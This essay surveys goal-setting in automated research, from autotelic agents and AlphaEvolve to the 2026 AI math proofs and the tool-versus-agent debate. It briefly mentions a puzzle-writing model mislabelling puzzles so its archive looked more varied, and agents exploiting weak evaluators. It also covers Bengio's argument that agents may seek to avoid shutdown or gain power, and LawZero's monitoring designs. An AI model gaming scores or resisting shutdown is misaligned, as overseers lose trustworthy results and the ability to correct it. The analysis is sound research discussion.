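Designers do not always have to specify the goal space by hand. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019), a neural network learned a compact description of Lenia's patterns during exploration, and goals were points in that description. According to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), this was about as efficient as using a network trained beforehand. The designers still chose the network and what it had to describe, but they did not have to decide which features of a pattern would matter.

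### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) brought self-set goals to language models with an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, proposed each task after reading a summary of the agent's surroundings, possessions and past successes and failures. It then wrote a program to carry out the task, and another instance of GPT-4 checked the result. The agent stored programs that worked and reused them for harder tasks. It found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents in the comparison.

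Wang and colleagues also replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed. With tasks in random order, the agent found 93% fewer different items, because many tasks came before it could do them. It also found fewer with a curriculum written by people than with GPT-4's. But the human curriculum was a ten-step list for mining a diamond, so a list aimed at variety would have been a fairer comparison.

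The researchers, not the agent, also set the overall aim. Their prompt told it to discover as many diverse things as possible and asked that the next task not be too hard. When people instead broke a building project into steps, Voyager followed the steps and built a house. The experiment shows that the order of tasks greatly affected how well a 2023 agent performed, and that a language model could supply a good order without a Minecraft expert. It does not show whether the same tasks would have worked less well if a person had proposed them.

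### Language models that set themselves problems

Later systems set goals in text and code. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, which writes programming puzzles. ACES picks a combination of programming skills as its target, then gives a language model earlier puzzles as examples and prompts it to write a difficult puzzle that needs those skills. It measures difficulty by how often another model, Llama-3-70B, fails to solve the puzzle. Across 11 code-writing models, the puzzles were on average three times as challenging as those in existing benchmarks.

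ACES also showed how a rule for choosing goals can fail. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a test in which the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The model that wrote the puzzles began to describe simple ones as needing skills they did not need, and the model that labelled them accepted the descriptions, so the archive looked more varied than it was.

MAGELLAN estimates an agent's learning progress when there are too many goals to test one by one. It uses a language model to estimate the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal, so practice on one goal also updates the estimate for similar ones. Gaven and colleagues tested it in a text game about growing plants and animals, with 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water that plants need. Only 0.1% were possible goals that involved growing carnivores, which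 were the hardest kind.

After 500,000 practice episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category of possible goal. Picking goals at random did not reach that level, so this is better evidence for a good selection rule than the joystick experiment. But a version in which experts had sorted the goals into groups learned faster. They had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the agent could easily avoid. Human knowledge about which goals were worth trying improved on the agent's own selection. The agent was a very small language model, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to real-world open-ended learning.

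### Does the agent have to do the choosing?

Colas and colleagues divide goal-setting into four tasks: describing goals, defining which goals are valid, choosing one to pursue, and judging whether the agent has achieved it. They call an agent autotelic if it chooses which goal to pursue, and acknowledge that in most published systems engineers define the goals and rewards. Some agents build their own goals from past experience, but they say this "drastically limits exploration" because such an agent cannot aim beyond the range of what it has already encountered. One exception, IMAGINE, creates new goals by recombining words from earlier ones.

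The newer language-model systems also depend on choices that people made. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that these systems use an explicit rule for what is interesting, a reward, or a program that checks answers to filter or improve the problems they generate. The rule for what is interesting matters because a language model may not choose goals as a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such a difference in a controlled experiment.

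The claim that only autotelic agents can build an open repertoire of skills has a deeper problem. Whether an agent counts as autotelic depends partly on where one draws its boundary. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, selects at the start of each training episode how much weight to give to outside rewards and how much to its own curiosity reward. Its designers described this as a way of adjusting rewards and did not mention goals. Colas and colleagues say that Agent57 becomes autotelic if one treats the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. But redrawing the boundary doesn't change the program or what it learns.

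If a separate program sent the joystick robot the same goals in the same order, the robot would learn the same skills. Gaven and colleagues mention that educational software already uses learning progress to choose exercises for students, who benefit even though they don't set these goals themselves. Learners seem to need varied goals that they can nearly achieve, whoever sets them. A person could hardly choose 5,000 goals for five-second movements, but people can write a program to choose them.

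The claim that an agent must choose its own goals is therefore too strong. It is more convincing as a warning that designers cannot list every useful skill in advance, and that one fixed target may give a learner nothing to build on.

### From skills to research

Most of these experiments measure skills, which only have to be new to the agent. Voyager's diamond tools were familiar to Minecraft players, and the engineers who built the joystick robot knew how to switch on its lights. A research result must also be new to other people. Colas and colleagues distinguish task goals, which concern the state of the world, from learning goals, which concern what the agent knows. Research questions are mostly learning goals, while most of the agents in their survey pursue task goals.

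Goal exploration also assumes that the agent can score any trial against any goal. Scoring is easy when the goal is a position for a ball, and possible when it is a speed for a droplet. It is much harder for a goal such as explaining why temperature changes the droplets' motion, because someone has to judge whether the explanation is right.

Learning progress fits research questions poorly for another reason. It compares success rates over repeated attempts, but a mathematician proves a given theorem once. Until then the success rate is zero, and the rule treats the theorem like the impossible goal in the example. Researchers can look for signs of partial progress, such as a proof of a special case, but they then need a way to judge whether the special case brings them closer to proving the theorem.

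It is also unclear how to tell whether an autotelic agent has chosen good goals. Colas and colleagues want such agents to produce behaviour that people find interesting, and conclude that people have to judge this subjectively. They suggest several more objective comparisons, including testing agents on goals that the experimenter chose and kept out of training. Such tests can usefully show that practising its own goals prepares an agent for other people's goals, but they don't show that its own goals were worth pursuing.

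The chemistry robot comes closest to research, because nobody knew what its droplets would do. Its success suggests that letting a machine choose its own targets helps map an unfamiliar system when people know what to measure but not which results are possible. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists similar uses in biology and physics.

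## The case that people can set the problem and machines can do the rest

The most celebrated AI results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed long before and already knew were important. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians have asked since the 1930s whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. These results are the best evidence for the view that people can choose the scope, the question and the test for success, and leave the rest to machines. If a system restricted in this way can settle the hardest questions people know how to ask, it is not obvious what research would gain from letting it choose different ones.

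In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) expect research to move toward a division of work in which people choose what is worth pursuing, define the measure of success and check that results are valid, while agents do most of the exploring.

The table shows who decided what in five results from 2026. Lean, which appears in every row, is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

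| Result | Who posed the question | What people chose during the work | What the system chose | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the critical line (August) | Number theorists, though the prompt asked for the Riemann hypothesis | When to try again | The approach, and which related result to prove | Lean and two mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Mathematicians since the 1930s; the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the wording in 2000 | Which versions to try, where to put agents, when to pool findings | The construction and the lemmas | Lean |
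| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | Subhash Khot, 2002 | Probably little beyond the prompt | The construction and the lemmas | Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | Nothing, for the core of Anthropic's version | The algorithm | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | The initial line of attack | Much of the argument after that | Lean |

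### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations no longer describe it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

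On September 1, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had fallen, OpenAI's researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also assigned easier problems, including a similar one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved one version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

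The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and share them. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

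People steered the work between rounds, but agents found the solution, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. Earlier human work also provided part of the direction. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The force driving that flow was not smooth, and the missing step was to make it smooth.

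The Euler problem turned out to be a stepping stone. Its answer changed people's estimate of which other question could be answered, so they switched goals themselves, whereas MAP-Elites switches goals by a fixed rule.

### The October results

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem, such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. One fast algorithm always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

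Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, said that the model had invented a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction (reported in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Moshkovitz still suspected that a more natural code might work. The model had therefore chosen a direction that an expert on the problem had not. Three computer scientists also rushed out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

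The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. About 63% of the 372 results solve the problem fully, and another 27% solve special cases. Almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so people can have done little to steer the work. The model produced a result for only about one problem in eleven, but each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so OpenAI could afford many failures.

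The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted later that month. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a Lean proof, and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm with no human input.

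People can set a question without knowing the answer, or even guessing it correctly. Many computer scientists had built results on the assumption that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. Aaronson gives another example from the October 6 release, a problem about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The model proved the opposite of what most researchers expected.

### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

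The zeta function carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on it.

Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

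The model raised the proved share of zeros on the line to 67.2%, though it did not prove the hypothesis. It combined two recent lines of work with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Subagents searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and checked 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then validated the paper, and the model worked with another staff member on a Lean proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a later proof recovered the same bounds by a different method.

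In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This time the person's expertise seems to have mattered. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two very different techniques that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is the argument's chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over prime powers up to X.

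Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, says that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the human who guided the AI. But nobody has shown how far Claude would have got alone. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) does not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in directing AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but expects that both contributed.

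The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. It used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched an existing formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several separately written programs to check the proof itself (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

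### AlphaEvolve and the role of the evaluator

Lean either accepts a finished proof or rejects it. Other systems work toward a numerical score, and AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. One of their test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length one, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search runs as follows:

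1. **People supply a starting program and an evaluator.** The program outputs the position and size of each circle. The evaluator checks that the circles fit and adds up their radii.
2. **A database stores the programs and their scores.** At first it holds only the starting program.
3. **The system picks a parent program** from the database, along with a few others as sources of ideas, and puts them into a prompt.
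4. **A language model proposes changes** to the parent's code.
5. **The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.** Quick tests can come first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
6. **The database keeps promising programs.** To keep variety, its selection rule draws on MAP-Elites and on separate populations that evolve side by side. The system then returns to step 3.

AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum for the circles from 2.634 to 2.635. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. Google also used it to improve how its data centres schedule work.

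Successors such as ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve keep this basic loop. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also use the score to train the language model during the search. EurekAgent drops most of the fixed procedure. People give it a problem, a budget and an evaluator, and general-purpose coding agents choose their own strategies. In each round one agent proposes several hypotheses, and separate agents test them without seeing one another's work.

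Xin and colleagues let agents submit solutions and receive scores, but not read or change the evaluator's code, because agents in other research systems have exploited weak evaluators. Such measures matter more as the search gets better, because a stronger search is also more likely to find ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

EurekAgent raised the AI record for the circle packing from 2.635986 to 2.635999, a gain of about 0.0005%, for less than $11 in model fees. It also wrote a program for graphics chips that runs in 2,005 microseconds, compared with 2,096 for the best human version. The evaluator's scores show that both are improvements, but someone still has to judge whether either was worth having.

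### DeepScientist's argument for assigned goals

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that assigned goals make automated research better. They say that earlier systems, lacking clearly defined scientific goals, often recombined existing methods blindly and produced papers that human reviewers found naive. To avoid this, they gave DeepScientist three machine-learning problems on which people had recently made progress. For each, they reproduced the best human method and had the system try to beat it.

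DeepScientist looks for a limitation in the existing method and proposes ways around it. A language model rates each idea from 0 to 100 for usefulness (u), quality (q) and exploration value (e), meaning how much the system might learn by trying something uncertain. The system then tests the idea with the highest value of

w₁u + w₂q + κe,

where w₁ and w₂ set the weight of the first two ratings and κ sets how strongly the system favours exploration. Suppose both weights are 1. A safe idea has ratings of 60, 60 and 20, and an unusual one has 50, 40 and 80. If κ is 0, the safe idea wins by 120 to 90. If κ is 1, the unusual one wins by 170 to 140. Successful ideas go on to further experiments and a written paper, and the system uses its record of successes and failures to generate new ideas.

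| Problem | Best human method | DeepScientist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which AI agent caused a group's failure (accuracy on machine-generated cases) | 16.7% | 47.5% |
| Making a language model run faster (tokens per second) | 190.25 | 193.90 |
| Detecting AI-written text (chance of ranking an AI text above a human one) | 0.800 | 0.863 |

In about a month, the system generated some 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and made progress with 21. Three human experts checked its output and filtered out hallucinations. Weng and colleagues conclude that choosing which ideas to test has become the bottleneck. They used models from 2025, and a current model would probably waste fewer attempts.

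These results show that a machine can beat recent human methods on assigned problems. But it is unclear whether assigning the problems made the difference, because Weng and colleagues did not run the same system, on the same budget, with problems it chose itself for comparison. DeepScientist also differed from earlier systems in its models, its memory and the amount of computing it used.

A later system, ScientistTwo, made improvements on 86 of 107 problems. This rate can't be compared directly with DeepScientist's 21 successes from 5,000 ideas, because it is measured per problem rather than per idea. A system that tries thousands of ideas on a problem needs only one of them to work.

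### Fields without a known question or a cheap check

In the mathematical cases, people already knew the question mattered, and a computer could check the answer with little computation. Many fields lack one or both of these advantages.

It can take a lot of research to learn that a question matters. Complexity theorists cared about the Unique Games Conjecture because they had spent two decades deriving its consequences for other problems. Khot's contribution was to state the conjecture, and none of the 2026 results tests whether a machine could have done that. They also provide little evidence about a young field where nobody has yet found the right questions.

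An easy way to check results matters just as much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof was the only reason to take Alpöge's argument seriously, because the outline made no sense to specialists. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had an argument they could not assess, despite having an assigned question and a capable machine. Only 42% of the October 6 results came with complete Lean proofs, and by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs could have issues.

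Even a perfect check covers only what people give it to check. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the explanation that people read. Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and if so, a proof that Lean accepts only partly achieves it. Aaronson noted the day after the October 6 release that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

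Outside mathematics, checks are often slower and less complete. A group developing a battery electrolyte has to wait for 200 charging cycles, and a score for capacity leaves out cost and fire risk unless someone includes them. People can still assign a machine questions that no score covers, but they have to judge the answers themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who gave swarms of agents only a scope, estimated that reviewing all the output would take months.

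The 2026 results also seem to contradict Lehman and Stanley, who expected that pursuing an ambitious objective directly would prevent people from reaching it. These systems aimed directly at some of the most ambitious objectives in mathematics and reached them. One reason may be that Lean gives no partial credit, so the search had no misleading score to follow into a dead end. The agents had to judge for themselves which partial results were promising.

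Another reason may be that people had already developed many of the ideas these results needed. The Navier–Stokes proof built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, and the zeta result combined existing research that nobody had connected before. Torres mentions a number theorist's comment that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Machines that work only on assigned questions can use these ideas, but the 2026 results do not show whether they would also produce new ones for later research to build on.

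### Is choosing a lemma setting a goal?

A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. A system that decides to prove a lemma has set itself only a subgoal, because the lemma is meant to help answer a question that someone else chose. If the lemma stops helping, the system should drop it and keep the question. Choosing an approach, such as the new code in the Unique Games proof, is a bigger decision because it sets the direction of the work and may determine which lemmas are worth trying.

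These systems therefore chose many of their own goals, even though people had chosen the questions. The results show that a machine can make a major discovery without choosing its own question, but not that it can do so without choosing its own directions, because in most of the cases the system was free to choose them. The Riemann proof is the main exception, since Alpöge picked the initial line of attack.

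The zeta result is harder to classify. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the model answered a different question. Number theorists had been raising the proved share of zeros for decades, so the model did not invent that question, but nobody had asked the model to work on it. By Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard, under which selecting among existing goals is enough, the model chose its own question. It could have discarded the bound as a subgoal that failed to lead to the full proof, but the result survived because the model and the people at Anthropic recognised its value.

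A project to prove a single result ends with the proof, but open-ended research also needs someone to decide what to work on next. During the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI's researchers made that decision when they saw the Euler solution and reassigned the agents.

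## The dispute over whether restricted AI can compete

The 2026 results show that machines can make major discoveries on questions that people assign. But if a freer system learns faster, or if customers prefer it, a developer that restricts its machines may still lose to one that doesn't.

Most of the debate over whether restricted AI can compete concerns tools and agents. A tool gives people information or advice, while an agent acts on its own. An agent can act on its own without choosing its own question, just as a self-driving car can drive to an address its passenger picked. An argument that agents will beat tools may therefore have no bearing on who should choose the questions.

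### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent with a goal built in. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought advanced AI could instead work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows a person the action, its probable results and the alternatives. Karnofsky noted that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and expected that they could do the same with a very intelligent system by leaving out the instruction to act.

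*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, shows the appeal of having a person review an AI's plans. It imagines an AI that is told to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A person who reads both can reject the first.

Research needs new data, though, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can explain what further data would help and why. People could later let it collect some data without asking, removing human review from one step at a time after seeing that the step worked well.

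Karnofsky also considered the objection that people will build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should be used to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reply doesn't show that a tool would outcompete an agent.

*Tools want to become agents* raises the further problem that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every available resource, including the AI itself. If a laboratory asks a tool for the best way to develop a cold-weather electrolyte, the answer may be to let the tool run the laboratory. People can refuse, but then they have to accept a plan that the tool rates lower.

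### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task. His slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Some of those tasks involve developing new AI services, so automating them speeds up further automation. The collection can then become generally capable without any one agent that wants something.

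For the battery group, one service might search the literature, another might propose solvents and a third might run the tests. The group could also buy an agent, but Drexler regards agents as an optional product. The online reference entry *comprehensive ai services* quotes him as saying that they are not "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

In Drexler's model, the customer chooses the question by deciding which services to order. Proposing questions is also a task, so the customer could order a list of promising questions and pick from it. Machines can therefore contribute ideas at every level while people make the decisions, provided people have time to make them.

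### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a stricter limit. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that even an agent with a harmless goal may adopt dangerous subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power, because these help with almost any goal. Assigning the agent a question doesn't remove this danger if it can still choose and pursue its own subgoals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world.

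It would have two main parts. The **world model** generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length)

A theory's weight rises with how well it predicts the data and falls with its length in bits. If two theories predict the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

The **inference machine** answers questions. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is to be true by averaging over the theories:

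P(Y | X, data) = sum over all theories of P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

There are far too many theories to do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result.

Suppose the battery group's cells perform badly in the cold, and two theories explain this equally well. Either the solvent holds the lithium ions too tightly, or a film on the electrode blocks them. A new, weakly binding solvent has a 90% chance of improving the cells under the solvent theory and a 10% chance under the film theory. The machine should average the two and estimate a 50% chance. A system that had settled on the solvent theory would estimate 90%, which is more confidence than the data justify.

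Bengio and colleagues try to keep goals out of the machine in several ways. It trains on a fixed set of data, so it never receives a reward for what happens after people use its answers. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a hidden plan to persist.

### How it would choose experiments

Scientist AI would also suggest experiments for people to carry out. It would favour those with a high information gain, meaning that the result should greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment can provide at most one bit of information, which is enough to settle which is right. The table continues the invented example.

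| Experiment | Chance of improvement if the solvent theory is right | Chance if the film theory is right | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the weakly binding solvent | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Add a salt that thins the film | 40% | 80% | 0.12 bits |
| Test the same cells again | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |

Switching the solvent is the best test because the two theories disagree most about its result. Testing the same cells again can't help, because both theories predict the same thing.

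Real research involves too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative ones more often. It would learn from simulations in which the system picks a possible experiment, draws a theory from those it considers plausible, and simulates the result the experiment would produce if that theory were true. Another copy of Scientist AI could block dangerous proposals. After running an experiment, people would add the result to the data, and the cycle would start again.

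### LawZero's progress in 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, which develops Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million more (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*).

Its main theoretical result came in mid-2026, when *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal safety argument for the part that makes predictions, now called the Predictor. The paper also specifies how the Predictor should treat text. If an article reports that an electrolyte works at −20 °C, the data record only that the article made this claim. Whether the electrolyte works is a separate hypothesis, and the Predictor estimates its probability. This should keep the Predictor from imitating what people write, including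 the goals they express.

They prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require consistent false reassurances across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

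Those expectations are based on arguments, not measurements. The paper also gives requirements for converting text into the right form, but no finished algorithm. It does not address misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

Much of the plan concerns supervising other systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes an AI that would monitor, evaluate and block models already in use. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms before the agent may go ahead. This could make agents safer, but it wouldn't test whether Scientist AI can do research as well as agents can.

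### Gwern's argument for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs economically and be more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with the delay caused by human review. If review takes a share h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but players later mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

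Customers also want results more than advice. As Gwern puts it, people want to be at their destination without driving more than they want good directions from Google Maps. Regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to use them to remain.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can make choices about its own learning. Gwern's examples include:

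- **Computation:** which parts of an input to focus on, and how long to keep working on it.
- **Training:** which examples to learn from, and how much to change after each one.
- **Design:** how to arrange the neural network.
- **Data:** which new examples to request, and which experiment to run next.

Choosing each measurement based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. For example, finding an electrolyte's freezing point to within 0.1 °C in a range of 100 °C could take about 1,000 measurements if a chemist tested every step. A machine that chooses each temperature after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten.

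Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which first learned to predict moves in records of human games, as a tool might. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that the records didn't contain.

Finally, Gwern argues that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always refrain from acting. An agent should therefore do at least as well as a tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

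### Replies to Gwern

Language models complicate the argument about intelligence because they learn a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing their data or acting on the world. Prediction alone can therefore take a system further than the essay suggests. But Gwern was also struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after this kind of training, so such a system may be easy to turn into an agent. LawZero treats text in a way meant to prevent this.

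Bengio and colleagues address the worry that a system without goals would lose to its competitors. They accept that a competitive system may need to search, use tools and run experiments. In their design, people or ordinary program code would direct these actions under rules that others can inspect, and the Predictor would only supply probabilities. They would not let the Predictor learn from the effects of its own answers. AlphaGo made its greatest gains through that kind of learning, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a system can reach the same level without learning from the consequences of what it does.

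Bengio's group doesn't rely on Scientist AI winning in the market. In their 2025 paper, they write that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve this problem. They hope that a safer way to obtain many of AI's benefits would make coordination easier.

The mathematical results of 2026 support Gwern's view that agents are more useful than systems that only advise. If a person had needed to approve every numerical check behind Anthropic's zeta result, the work would have taken much longer.

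### Which choices the arguments support

The designs differ in who decides what.

| Level | Tool AI | AI services | Scientist AI | Gwern's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and question | People | People, who may order suggestions | People | People, in the examples given |
| Direction | Machine suggests, people decide | Machine or people | Machine weighs theories, people decide which to test | Machine |
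| Objective | People | People, for each task | People fix it as accuracy and information gain | Usually people |
| Subgoals | Machine suggests, people act | Machine, within each task | Machine suggests experiments, people run them | Machine |

Gwern's examples strongly support letting a machine choose its computations, data and experiments. But these choices are subgoals that serve a goal people set. The chemist asked for the freezing point, and people gave AlphaGo the goal of winning at Go.

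Gwern notes that a system can learn its own objective, in the form of a loss function, which measures the error that training reduces. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the second network's output is used to score the first. But people chose the real images, so people still determined what counts as success.

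The argument about delay might also apply to choosing questions. If a person takes one day to choose a question and a machine takes 99 days to answer it, letting the machine choose would save at most 1% of the time. If the machine answers in one day, the saving could be as much as half. People can reduce the delay by preparing questions in advance, as OpenAI did when it posed about 4,000 problems to one model, but not when each question depends on the previous answer. Researchers would need to measure how much delay human choices add in practice.

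Customer demand mostly favors restricted AI, because customers want machines that achieve the customer's goal. A passenger who is glad not to drive would still object to a car that picked the destination. A funder who wants discoveries of any kind might be an exception.

The claim that an agent can always match a tool depends on a shared measure of success. Two Go programs have one because they can play each other. But if one machine develops the battery it was asked for and another switches to solar cells, someone has to decide which result is worth more. This makes the claim harder to apply to the choice of question, even though a machine free to choose its own could still accept the assigned one. Gwern's reasons therefore support free choice of subgoals and often of directions, but only weakly support letting machines choose the question.

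### When ranking experiments becomes choosing a direction

Scientist AI may influence research more than its description as a predictor suggests. In the battery example, the machine generated both theories and ranked the solvent test highest. If the group always runs the top-ranked experiment, the machine is in effect choosing the direction of the research, even though a chemist does the lab work.

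Whether the machine also chooses the question depends on which theories count towards information gain. If people ask why the cells fail in the cold, only theories about that count. If the machine tries to reduce uncertainty about everything in its data, an experiment on batteries is ranked against one on distant stars, and the ranking determines which question the laboratory takes up. Information gain would be a poor guide to that choice, because learning a trivial fact can provide as many bits as learning the cause of a disease.

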